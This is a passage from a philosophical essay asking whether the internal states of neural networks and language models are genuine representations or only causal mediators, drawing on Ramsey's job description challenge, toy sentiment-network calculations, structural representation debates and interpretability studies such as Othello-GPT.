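The toy network shows what this involves. Suppose that its output is sigmoid(w × h) and that w starts at 0, so h has no influence and every review gets a score of 0.5. With the standard measure of error, each review pushes w by an amount proportional to

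(label - output) × h

where the label is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. Take ten reviews in which h is either 1 or -1. In nine of them h has the right sign, and the tenth is a sarcastic review that h gets wrong. Each of the nine pushes w up by 0.5 and the tenth pushes it down by 0.5, so the average push is 0.4 upwards. Repeated steps bring w to about 2.2, where the output for h = 1 is 0.9. If h had the right sign in only five of the ten reviews, the pushes would cancel and w would stay at 0.

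So training gives h its influence because h carries information about the labels, which is very close to what Dretske requires. But Ramsey can accept the whole calculation and still deny that h is a representation, since gunmakers also choose firing pins for their reliability, and on his view firing pins don't represent anything. Before training recruits h, while w is still 0, h already carries the same information, so a probe's success is weak evidence of recruitment.

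In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make the most detailed case that training can give a language model's states functions of the right kind. They require that a state carry information about the world, that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information, and that the system use the state because of that information. They don't claim that a model that meets these conditions understands anything.

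Language models learn from text, so they are connected to the world through the people who wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this indirect connection is enough for a model's states to be about things in the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

The harder question is whether training selects states for their relation to the world or only for their relation to other text. A language model's immediate task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and success depends only on the text. But developers usually train chatbots further on human preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. Developers then adjust the model's weights to make the preferred answers more likely. States that help the model give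 true answers survive this process because they carry information about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function. A model that sometimes gives false answers can still have such states, just as a frog that strikes at a pellet can still have bug detectors.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that corresponded to the state of each square, and when they changed the activations along one of these directions to "flip" a piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the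 altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such cases only in limited domains, since few kinds of text follow rules as strict as a game's. The sentiment unit might be another case, because it also arose from predicting text, but a reviewer's opinion constrains the next character much less than an Othello board constrains the next move.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should determine whether a model's states are about anything, when most of the model's abilities come from earlier training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate. Simple animals can have meaningful internal states, and a system could produce impressive output without having any. Their reply seems right if one already accepts that functions give states their content.

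Wojciech Kryszak raises a more serious difficulty in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper. Engineers also tune the simple controllers that regulate machines, and they choose the controllers' internal states because they guide successful behaviour. Kryszak asks how these controllers differ from neural networks. This is close to the problem of the firing pin, and selection alone cannot solve it, since both systems have a history of selection. The answer would have to come from the further requirement that the system use a state because of the information it carries. Ramsey would want to know how that differs from using the state because it responds reliably.

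The appeal to history has the same difficulty as Rupert's appeal to training, because both imply that two networks can work identically when only one of them has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if an untrained network happened to start with exactly the same weights as a trained chatbot, its states would not be about anything, though a little further training could begin to give them functions.

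A 2026 conference abstract, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, is more cautious about training. One of the three options it sets out is that existing theories of representation apply unchanged to AI systems, which it presents as unlikely. Those theories normally rely on direct causal links to the world and on natural selection, and most of these systems have neither. It is also unclear whether training a network is the kind of learning that can give states representational functions.

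Another option is to adapt the theories so that indirect links and selection by training are enough. The abstract describes this as plausible but incomplete, because it also requires showing that training selects states for tracking the world rather than for tracking how people represent it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's judges illustrate the problem, since real judges can reward only what they believe to be true. Where they share a mistake, training will favour states that track it. Similarly, the labels in the toy example record what somebody thought of each review, and w grows because h agrees with those labels. If training selects only for agreement with people, a network's states might represent human ways of representing things rather than the things themselves.

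The remaining option is to develop a substantially different theory for artificial networks. If that theory also relied on information and selection, it might only be an adapted version of the old ones. If it did not, researchers would have less reason to apply the methods of cognitive science to these networks, since those methods come with assumptions about representation developed for brains.

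## Use and error: tests for telling a representation from a causal mediator

A history of selection is not enough to distinguish a representation from a causal mediator, because gunmakers also select firing pins, which are causal mediators but not representations. If there is a difference, it should lie in how the system uses the state now, and experiments might be able to find it.

The toy sentiment network provides a hard case. Suppose a reviewer sarcastically writes "Great, just great" about a film. The network counts two positive words and no negative ones, so h = 2 and the output is sigmoid(4), or 0.98. This verdict is wrong, but whether h is also wrong depends on what, if anything, it represents. If h represents the reviewer's opinion, it misrepresents it. If h represents the balance of positive and negative words, it is correct, and the mistake occurs when the network turns that balance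 into a verdict. If h is only a causal mediator, it is neither right nor wrong.

Probing and intervention do not settle whether h is a representation or only a causal mediator. A probe can predict opinions from h fairly well and word balance perfectly, but any state that responds to words would allow this, whatever it represented. Forcing h from 2 to -2 lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.02, as we should expect under all three descriptions.

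### What the statistics can show

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for representations into four kinds in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They consider a neural response r, a feature s that it might represent, and other features n. Three of their definitions use entropy (H), which measures uncertainty about a variable, and mutual information (I), which measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given", so H(r|s) is the uncertainty that remains about r once s is known.

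- **Sensitivity** is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- **Specificity** is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains.
- **Invariance** is 1 - I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). It equals 1 if the other features make no further difference to the response once s is fixed.
- **Functionality** has no such formula. A response is functional if later processes get their information about the feature from it and use that information.

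Suppose that five of the ten reviewers in the training example liked the film and five disliked it. One of those who disliked it was sarcastic, so h is 1 for six reviews and -1 for four. Without h, there is one bit of uncertainty about a reviewer's opinion. If h is -1, the reviewer certainly disliked the film. If h is 1, the odds are five to one that the reviewer liked it, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. On average 0.39 bits remain, so h removes 0.61 bits. The table compares opinion with word balance, which h copies exactly.

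| Measure for h | Reviewer's opinion | Word balance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.61 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.63 | 1 |
| Sensitivity with the other feature held fixed | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters most. Pohl and colleagues explain why with an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If the red apples are ripe and the green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The experimenters need some ripe green apples to tell the two apart. Sarcastic reviews likewise separate wording from sentiment, and they show that h follows the wording.

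But the figures would look the same even if h did represent opinion. The network has access to opinions only through words, so h cannot vary with opinion once the words are fixed. Likewise, once the size, shade and movement of a dot are fixed, the firing of a frog's bug detectors gives no further information about whether the dot is a bug. If a state always represented the feature with the best score, it would tend to represent its nearest reliable cause, and there would be very little misrepresentation. Pohl and colleagues do not propose this rule. They accept that someone who is bad at identifying trees may represent a tree as a beech and often be wrong.

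Showing functionality calls for causal evidence, because a state can carry information that nothing uses. For example, activity may spill over from one brain area into another that plays no part in the task, and the second area then carries some of the same information. Pohl and colleagues therefore especially value experiments that change the response while keeping the stimulus the same. In one such experiment, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons in the middle temporal area of monkeys' brains, where each neuron responds most strongly to movement in a preferred direction. This biased the monkeys' reports of movement towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction.

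### Usable information, actual use and error

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. At the information level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the usable level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could read, which researchers often test with a simple probe. At the used level, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour. A person watching a field of moving dots may have states that carry information about many individual dots, but only some of those states may influence the person's judgement of the overall direction. They don't rank the levels, because each serves a different kind of research.

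The levels differ in how they treat mistakes. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that outlets and faces produced identical activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. At the information level, this activity would correctly represent "a face or a face-like object". At the usable level, if researchers take the relevant task to be identifying other people, the activity would misrepresent the outlet.

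By the same reasoning, h misrepresents the sarcastic review if the network's task is to judge opinions, but represents it correctly if the task is to measure wording. The training labels recorded opinions, which is some reason to describe the task as judging opinions. But Baker and colleagues concede that nothing at the usable level settles disagreements about how to describe a system's task.

At the used level, researchers start from a particular error and look for the state that caused it. If someone's hand closes on empty air, they look for a state that had the same effect it would have had if an object were there. In the toy network that state is h, since h = 2 produced a verdict that would have suited a sincere rave review. But Baker and colleagues also describe misuse, an error in which a state carries good information that the system fails to use properly. Perhaps h carries correct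 information about the wording and the output formula misuses it. Tracing the error to h does not tell us whether h misrepresented something or was misused.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for deciding whether part of a language model represents a property, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopted them in 2025. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Neither a probe's accuracy nor a change in output can show that the third condition is met. But this condition is hard to apply to h without first deciding what h represents. The sarcastic review counts as misrepresentation only if h is about opinion. An experimenter could also create a mismatch by forcing h to -2 while the model processes a sincere rave, but h would then match neither the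 opinion nor the wording, so the experiment wouldn't show which one h represents.

### Would a causal mediator do just as well?

Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer have replied to the approach of Pohl and colleagues. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, they argue that researchers overstate how much positing neural representations improves prediction and explanation, because explanations in terms of causal mediators bring equivalent gains. They therefore want a higher standard of evidence, which might depend on how higher-level computational operations "consume" a neural state.

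The monkey experiment gives no reason to say that the stimulated neurons represent the direction of movement rather than merely mediate its effect on the decision. Suppose that they are only links in a causal chain from the eye to a decision. Movement in a certain direction normally makes them fire, and their firing pushes the decision towards that direction. Stimulating them should then bias the decision just as Salzman and colleagues observed.

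A firing pin would also do very well on the four dimensions. Its movement is highly sensitive to the trigger and specific to it, invariant to the colour of the gun, and functional at least in the causal sense, since blocking the pin prevents the shot. Pohl and colleagues could fairly answer that they set out to classify the evidence neuroscientists cite, not to define representation. But they also hope to help determine when the evidence for a representation is strong, and for that purpose the evidence should favour representation over its main rival.

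According to Sprevak and Fallon, Kenneth Aizawa objects that scientists need not rely on finding states that vary with features of the world. He thinks they can posit unobserved representations because these would explain observed behaviour, just as brain scientists posit other things they have not measured. In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa calls this abduction, which he defines as inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. Abduction is a legitimate way to argue, but it does not avoid Krakauer and Ramsey's point. If a causal mediator would explain the same behaviour, the behaviour gives no special support to a representation.

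In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa oppose a stricter standard. They think scientists should not abandon promising research just because philosophers want to stop counting mere causal detectors as representations, especially when the philosophical arguments are in dispute. But Krakauer and Ramsey could agree that all the experiments should continue and object only to the conclusions drawn from them.

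Ramsey criticised Millikan for not explaining what it means for part of a brain to consume a sign, but he and Krakauer need to explain it too, because they ask for evidence of consumption. If consuming a state means only being affected by it, then the primer in a cartridge consumes the movement of the firing pin, and evidence of consumption can't distinguish a representation from a causal mediator.

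### How later stages treat the state

The philosopher Rosa Cao offers a more definite test. In a passage quoted in Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025), she says that changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". A change in behaviour alone isn't enough, since damage to almost any part of a system has some effect. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, she wants a theory of representation to let researchers assign a role and a content to the mechanisms that produce behaviour, and also start from a representation and search for the mechanism that realises it.

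In the original toy network, the effect of changing h is equally intelligible whether h is about opinion or wording. A slightly larger network can separate the two. Add a unit c that is 1 when the text contains signs of sarcasm and 0 otherwise, and change the output to:

output = sigmoid(2h × (1 - 2c))

For "Great, just great", h is still 2 but c is now 1, so the output is sigmoid(-4), or 0.02, which is correctly unfavourable. We can then patch h = -2 from the network's run on a sincere, hostile review into the run on the sarcastic one, leaving c at 1. If h stood for the reviewer's opinion, this unfavourable value should produce an unfavourable verdict, but the output rises to 0.98. This fits h standing for the balance of words, since negative words said sarcastically suggest a favourable opinion. In this network, the product h × (1 - 2c) is a better candidate for a representation of opinion.

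So an intervention can favour one content over another when the later stages combine the state with other information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general account of when a system carries out a particular computation over its internal states. Their account uses causal abstraction, which matches the variables in a proposed computation to states of the network. If the network carries out that computation, changing one of these states should have the effect that the computation predicts for changing the matching variable. In the example, "measure the wording, then correct for sarcasm" predicts the result of the patch, but "judge the opinion, then report it" does not.

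A sceptic can still deny that h represents anything. Many staircases have a switch at each end, and whether moving one switch up turns the light on depends on the position of the other. The switches interact much as h and c do, but nobody thinks they represent anything. The patching experiment therefore helps answer Ramsey's question about content, which is what h represents if it represents something. It's weaker evidence on his question about function.

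Evidence that a network corrects its errors might do more to show that a state functions as a representation. Imagine a network that reads a review word by word and keeps a running estimate of the reviewer's opinion in a single unit. After "Great, just great", the unit stands at 2. The review continues, "I want my two hours back", and the unit drops to -2. That sentence contains none of the listed negative words, so the unit is not just counting words. If the network also undid other effects of the earlier value, such as a favourable summary it had begun to write, that would be some evidence that it treats 2 as a mistake about the reviewer. Ramsey could reply that machines reset their relays too. But describing the unit as a representation would now explain why the resetting happens when it does, across reviews that have no particular word in common.

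Cao doesn't require everyone to use "representation" in this demanding way. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), she was willing to let neuroscientists keep applying the term to things that have little to do with mental representations. She objected only to equivocating between the two uses and pretending that this explains something. Ward also quotes her as accepting that researchers sometimes overuse the term as shorthand for causal intermediaries.

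### States that direct behaviour

The tests so far apply to states that might describe something. For states that direct what a system does, Ward has two requirements. The state must be able to bring about an outcome through different behaviours, as in the grasping example, and it must make a specific causal contribution to that outcome. "Specific" roughly means that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum help a person keep their balance while throwing a ball, but they make the same contribution to many other actions, so they do not represent throwing.

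The different behaviours need only be possible. A brain state that always produced grasping through the same finger movements would still qualify if it would produce grasping through other movements after the loss of a finger. Ward sees a parallel with perception, where a state may count as a representation partly because it stays the same when an object looks different, for instance in changed lighting. In both cases, the system achieves something constant in varying conditions.

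By this criterion, the toy's h is a trigger, because it affects the output in only one way. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is a better candidate for a representation, because when they held it at 1, the network produced positive reviews using different sentences. A harder test would begin the review with a string of complaints and see whether the unit still led to a favourable verdict. Researchers would also need to try many values between -1 and 1 to learn whether the unit's contribution is specific in Ward's sense.

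Ward considers the objection that we can describe behaviours so finely that every trigger qualifies as a representation. A heart beating at 80 beats per minute does something slightly different from one beating at 90, yet both circulate the blood. One reply is that researchers' explanatory purposes decide which differences count, but then a state may be a representation in one context and not in another. Another reply counts two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that consumes the representation treats them differently. Ward admits that this second reply may be circular, or may replace the problem with a similar one. The problem is acute for language models because it is hard to say whether "a lovely film" and "a delight from start to finish" are two behaviours or one.

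The distinction between describing and directing also complicates experiments on language models. Yetman discusses work by Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found an internal feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge where it previously would not have and even identified itself as the bridge. If the feature means "this text is about the bridge", the intervention made it misrepresent the conversation. But if it means "write about the bridge", the model carried out the instruction and nothing was false.

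### The evidence from language models

Yetman argues that language models do sometimes rely on representations in a demanding sense. He gives four conditions which together are enough for a state to represent a feature:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can make its behaviour depend on the state in a way that is relevant to the state's content.
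- **Behaviour:** exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surrounding conditions.
- **Role:** the state is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

He chose "robust" rather than "successful" because someone who consistently holds a map upside down will consistently get lost but still has a map.

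The main alternative Yetman considers is a look-up table, which stores outputs with their inputs and retrieves them. A printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. He therefore looks for cases where models succeed on material they could not have memorised.

One of his cases is Othello-GPT, the network trained on records of Othello games. In its best run on ordinary data, 99.99% of its moves were legal. When the researchers trained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible game tree and tested it on games that included the missing part, 99.98% of its moves were legal. In another experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time.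 When they systematically rotated the pairings, so that every pair was new but the relations among colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. It was 13% with random pairings, which did not preserve those relations.

These results make pure memorisation unlikely in the cases tested. But Ramsey's rival explanation doesn't require memorisation. A network can compute new answers through a long series of causal mediators, as the toy network does whenever it processes a new review. Yetman acknowledges that flexible behaviour doesn't prove that a system has representations, and relies on experiments inside the networks for the rest of his case.

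A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property it is meant to find. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and the probes reached accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%. On negated versions of the statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so they had probably learned to detect a correlate of truth in the original statements. Yetman replies that an indirect correlation can still matter. Cells in an early visual area respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their activity as information about objects. That seems right, and it means that evidence about what a state represents has to come from the later processing.

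Khan and colleagues' 2026 study of emotion directions provides stronger evidence for some criteria than for others. The probes' success is good evidence of sensitivity and usable information. Erasing the directions had only a small effect, which is much weaker evidence that the model uses them. It doesn't rule out use, because the output may be what Yetman calls overdetermined, as when lightning and a grease fire set a house alight at the same time. Neither result bears on misrepresentation.

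Othello-GPT meets more of the criteria. A simple probe can read from its activations whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty", so the information is present in a usable format. When researchers flipped a piece in these activations, the model behaved as if the altered board were the real one, which shows that it uses the information. Since the altered board was false of the actual game, this is at least a good candidate for misrepresentation. The result also partly meets Krakauer and Ramsey's higher standard. Whether a move in Othello is legal depends on how pieces on several squares line up, so the effect of flipping one piece depends on the others. A relay with a single fixed effect could not produce this pattern, although a sufficiently complicated network of relays could.

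Even here, the model does not always use its information about the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that late in a game the model often computes its next move before the state of the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model can usually make a legal move without computing who owns the surrounding pieces.

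## Internal models: the kind of representation Ramsey accepts

If Othello-GPT works out its moves from an internal copy of the board, it may have a kind of representation that Ramsey accepts. He exempts internal models, such as maps and simulations, from his argument for elimination. A system with an internal model reasons about the model instead of the world. Ramsey thinks we couldn't explain why this works unless parts of the model stood for parts of the world.

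Imagine a delivery robot that can travel from a depot to a market over a bridge or through a tunnel. Its memory holds a number for each stretch of road:

| Stretch of road | Stored number |
|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 3 |
| Bridge to market | 4 |
| Depot to tunnel | 2 |
| Tunnel to market | 6 |

Before it leaves, the robot adds 3 + 4 = 7 for the bridge and 2 + 6 = 8 for the tunnel, and takes the route with the smaller total. We could follow the signals in its circuits to explain why it heads for the bridge. But to explain why it regularly finds the shorter route, we also have to mention that the numbers match the lengths of the roads in kilometres. So the numbers' content seems to matter to how the robot uses them, as Ramsey requires. The numbers form a structural representation because relations among them mirror relations among the roads. A bigger number goes with a longer road, and the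 sums match the lengths of whole routes.

### Does the similarity cause the success?

A deflationist could accept all this and still treat "the numbers stand for roads" as only a helpful way of talking. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, defend the stronger claim that the similarity between a model and its target is a cause of the system's success. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if intervening to change X would, in suitable conditions, also change Y.

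Suppose we change the robot's stored 4 to a 7. The total for the bridge becomes 10, so the robot takes the tunnel and travels 8 kilometres instead of 7. We have made the numbers less similar to the roads, and the robot does worse.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski distinguish what a system does from how well it performs. They use this distinction to answer the objection that, since we changed only a number, the number did the causal work and the similarity did none. With 7 stored, the robot takes the tunnel whatever the roads are like. But if a diversion lengthens the road from the bridge to the market to 7 kilometres, the tunnel becomes the better choice, and the same stored number helps. The robot's success therefore depends on how well its stored numbers match the roads.

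Gładziejewski and Miłkowski apply the same reasoning to rats. A rat's place cells fire when the rat is in particular locations, and cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the layout of a maze. They imagine an experiment that distorts this pattern, and predict that the rat would become worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

In a thermostat, by contrast, they think this similarity plays no role, because each shape of the metal strip only has to match its temperature, whatever its relation to the other shapes. The strip bends as the room warms, and its shape at 33°C is normally closer to its shape at 34°C than to its shape at 17°C. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33°C was closer to the one at 17°C, the thermostat would work as before, as long as the new shape still set the furnace correctly for 33°C.

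They also think detectors and models guide behaviour differently. Someone who knows a city well turns left on seeing the church, while a stranger with satellite navigation turns left because of what the device has computed from its map. Detectors guide behaviour in the first way, by reacting to the world, whereas a model can be used to predict what will happen or to test routes that nobody ever takes.

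### Facchin's argument against the exemption

Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that internal models do no better than receptors. He uses a demanding definition, due to Gładziejewski, with four conditions. The state must be structurally similar to its target, and the system must guide its actions by that similarity. The state must also be able to do its work without causal contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect the state's errors. Ordinary maps meet all four conditions. Facchin then argues as follows:

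1. Receptors are only causal mediators, so they fail the job description challenge.
2. Some receptors meet all four conditions.
3. So a state can meet all four conditions and still be only a causal mediator.
4. So meeting them is not enough to pass the challenge.

Facchin defends premise 2 one condition at a time. The similarity condition is easily met, since a receptor's states mirror the states of its target, as Morgan also argued. To show that systems use this similarity, he points out that the states must occur in the right order. If a room warms from 17°C to 33°C and then 34°C, but the thermostat's strip passes through the matching shapes in a different order, the furnace will come on at the wrong times.

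Facchin turns to real robots for the other two conditions. Harvey and colleagues built one that had to track a moving target. When it had no contact with the target, a touch receptor fed its own noisy output back into itself and set the robot spinning in search of the target. Bovet built a robot that detected errors by comparing each sense's input with the input predicted from the other senses, and the mismatch drove its motors. Facchin thinks this robot's receptors met all four conditions when the robot searched a maze for a reward.

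The appeal to order in time is the weak point. If the strip has the right shape at every moment, its shapes occur in the right order. Nobody could scramble the order while keeping each shape matched to its temperature, so no experiment could show that the order contributes anything further. The furnace responds only to the strip's present shape and never compares it with an earlier one, whereas the delivery robot compares totals and chooses the smaller.

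In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) suggests that the two sides mean different things by "using" a similarity. In a weak sense, a system uses a similarity if the similarity helps explain why each state occurs when it should, and receptors do this. In a stricter sense, the system must use relations among its states to deal with relations among things in the world. For example, a traveller going from Paris to Berlin uses the distances and connections between the dots on a map, as well as the dots themselves, to find the way. A still stricter definition requires some component of the system to respond to those relations.

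A map-like layout is a poor guide to whether the brain uses a group of cells as an internal model. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but Artiga notes that this layout may exist only because short connections save energy. A rat's place cells have no such layout, yet the rat may still use their joint activity to plan.

Facchin also offers an imaginary counterexample. Fires in a building leave heavy fumes near the floor, where the smoke alarm on the ceiling can't detect them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge during the fire and then keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge matches the fumes without any contact with them. The engineer then adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms the fire, so the system can correct its errors. The capacitor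 now meets all four conditions, but Facchin says it works only as a battery. Adding the timer can't have turned it into a representation, since the capacitor does what it did before.

The capacitor fails the stricter definitions because nothing in the alarm uses the relations between different levels of charge. The alarm rings until the charge gets too low. The capacitor is still harder to dismiss than the thermostat, because its charge has to run down at about the rate at which the ventilation clears the fumes, and one could call that a very small simulation.

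Another of Facchin's objections applies directly to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. A gun fires more randomly the less closely the position of its firing pin matches that of its trigger. So a match between an internal state and something else can cause success even where nothing represents anything, and causal relevance is not enough by itself for representation. But Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require the system to control its behaviour from within, and a firing pin only reacts to the trigger.

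### What is left of the exemption

In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) sort the objections to structural representation into five types. Three are conceptual. Some critics say that only whole people and animals can represent things, so it makes no sense to say that their parts do. Others, including Facchin, deny that the supposed representations do a representational job, and others doubt that they have any content. The other two types are empirical and concern whether our best theories of cognition really involve structural representations. A successful reply to Facchin would therefore answer only one of the five types.

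Lee and Calder suggest three replies to him. The first is to find a fifth condition that maps meet and receptors don't, though they admit that nobody has proposed a good one. The second is to spell out the existing conditions in more detail, perhaps treating representation as a matter of degree. The third is to accept that a few unusual receptors are representations. This would not make everything a representation, because a single neuron that fires at a stimulus still fails some of the conditions. But it might mean accepting the capacitor as a representation, and Artiga's stricter definitions suggest that the second reply can avoid this.

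Artiga doubts that more detail would save the exemption in its original form. Before a rat sets off, its place cells can fire in the same order as they will along the route. Artiga suspects that this offline use, which current input does not drive, is what makes the rat's map such a clear case of representation, rather than the rat's use of a structural similarity. Even simple detectors use similarity in the weak sense, whereas it is hard to explain how a system deals with absent things unless it represents them. He adds that the features in the stricter definitions often occur separately. For example, body clocks can keep time for days without light, yet they may only be detectors.

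Ramsey could concede much of this. On his account, a model always stands in for something else in reasoning, and a job can require several abilities that people often have separately. The delivery robot needs numbers that are available before the trip and match the roads, and neither feature would help it plan without the other. But then the exemption is narrower than the term "structural representation" suggests. It covers systems that work something out from the relations within a model, and excludes many states that merely resemble their targets.

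### Attention and recurrent networks

The same restriction applies to neural networks, where researchers often find that the geometry of the activations resembles something in the world. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a relation between activations represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network exploits it. Whether any operation does so depends partly on the network's architecture.

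Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to move information between words. An attention head computes a list of numbers, called a query, for the current word and another list, called a key, for each word it can draw on. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The larger the dot product for a word, the more information the head takes from it.

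Suppose a head's queries and keys place the twelve months evenly around a circle, with January at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5) and July at (-1, 0). The dot product of January and February is 1 × 0.87 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, and that of January and July is -1. The head therefore takes more information from mentions of nearby months. Rotating the whole circle leaves every dot product the same, so only the relations between the positions affect what the head does. The thermostat's behavior, by contrast, depends on its individual states rather than the relations between them.

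A simple recurrent network reads a text word by word and compresses what it has read into a single list of numbers, its hidden state. Mallory finds no operation in such a network that computes relations between the activations for different words. The activations for January and February might lie close together, but the network would not use that closeness to relate the months.

Closeness can also be useful because, if similar activations carry similar contents, a little noise causes only a small error. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, calls this arrangement "organization" and distinguishes it from structural representation. Mallory similarly distinguishes analogue from structural representation, but Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, holds that structural representations are just analogue ones. If Maley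 is right, the lack of a comparing operation is a weaker reason to deny that recurrent networks have structural representations.

Mallory's principle is more convincing than the verdict on recurrent networks. A network can learn to compare activations without a dot product. The toy sentiment network does this by computing h = p - n, and a recurrent network could likewise subtract one part of its hidden state from another. More elaborate recurrent networks, including the one Radford and colleagues trained, also multiply activations together. To find out whether a recurrent network exploits a relation, researchers have to study its trained weights and how its hidden state changes, including any attractors it settles into.

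Attention does not guarantee representation either, because every attention head computes dot products whether or not they correspond to anything outside the network. Mallory assumes that trained networks can represent things and asks what form their representations take. The argument therefore gives Ramsey a condition that internal models must meet, but it does not prove that any network has such a model.

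### What a language model would need

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets two conditions. Later processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among the model's internal states, and the model's success must depend on how well those relations correspond to relations in the world. The second condition rules out coincidental correspondences. Patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the match would not help the frog catch flies.

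Williams illustrates causal sensitivity with a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) of how language models name capital cities. At certain layers, a model added a list of numbers to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list while the model processed other countries could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model computes the step from France to Paris and then takes the same step from Poland, which would make it sensitive to a relation. But if the model has stored the list in its weights, it may be applying a fixed change to each country without comparing anything.

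It is harder to establish whether the model's success depends on the world, because the statistics of language also resemble the world. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. "Warsaw" would be a false answer but still the most likely next word. Williams argues that answering "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one further trained to give true answers. Even a pure text predictor might track real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write.

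Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two possibilities. People may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or these habits of speech, and see which adjustment improved its performance more. The measure of performance would have to suit the model's training.

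Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such an experiment on two models trained only to predict text. When they shifted the models' activations for cities away from the cities' true latitudes and longitudes, the models became much worse at naming each city's country. This suggests that the match with real geography matters. But they scored the answers by truth rather than by likelihood as text, and they didn't test whether a match with patterns of word use would have mattered more.

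## Tacit representation: do weights hold knowledge or only dispositions?

Othello-GPT's copy of the board consists of activations, so it lasts only while the network is processing a game. Whatever the network has learned about Othello in general is in its weights. Mallory therefore distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of its activations. But weights don't respond to anything while the network runs. If they represent anything, they must do so by disposing the network to behave in certain ways, and Ramsey denies that having a disposition is a way of representing.

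### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In 1982 the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways a system might represent something. Suppose a travel program's database contains the sentences "Oslo is north of Berlin" and "Berlin is north of Rome". The program represents these two facts explicitly, because it contains a string of symbols for each and has a way of reading them. It represents implicitly that Oslo is north of Rome, because this follows logically from what it stores. To draw that conclusion, the program must also behave as if it knew that any place north of Berlin is also north of any place south of Berlin. If the programmer built it to behave this way without storing the rule as a sentence in the database, it represents the rule tacitly.

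There is good reason to think that some know-how has to be tacit. The programmer could add the rule to the database as another sentence, but the program would then need a way of applying that sentence to the other two. If this took a further stored sentence, the program would need a way of applying that one too, and so on without end. At some point, the program has to apply a sentence correctly without a stored instruction for doing so.

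Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, defends the notion more broadly. Any intelligent system must obtain and use information about its surroundings, and Spitzer thinks that whatever conveys this information is a representation of some sort. One test case is the female cricket, which finds a mate by his song. A tube in her body transmits songs at the frequency her species uses, and each burst of song makes her turn and move some way towards the source. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that she does this without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer prefers to understand such cases in terms of tacit representations.

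### The receptor notion in reverse

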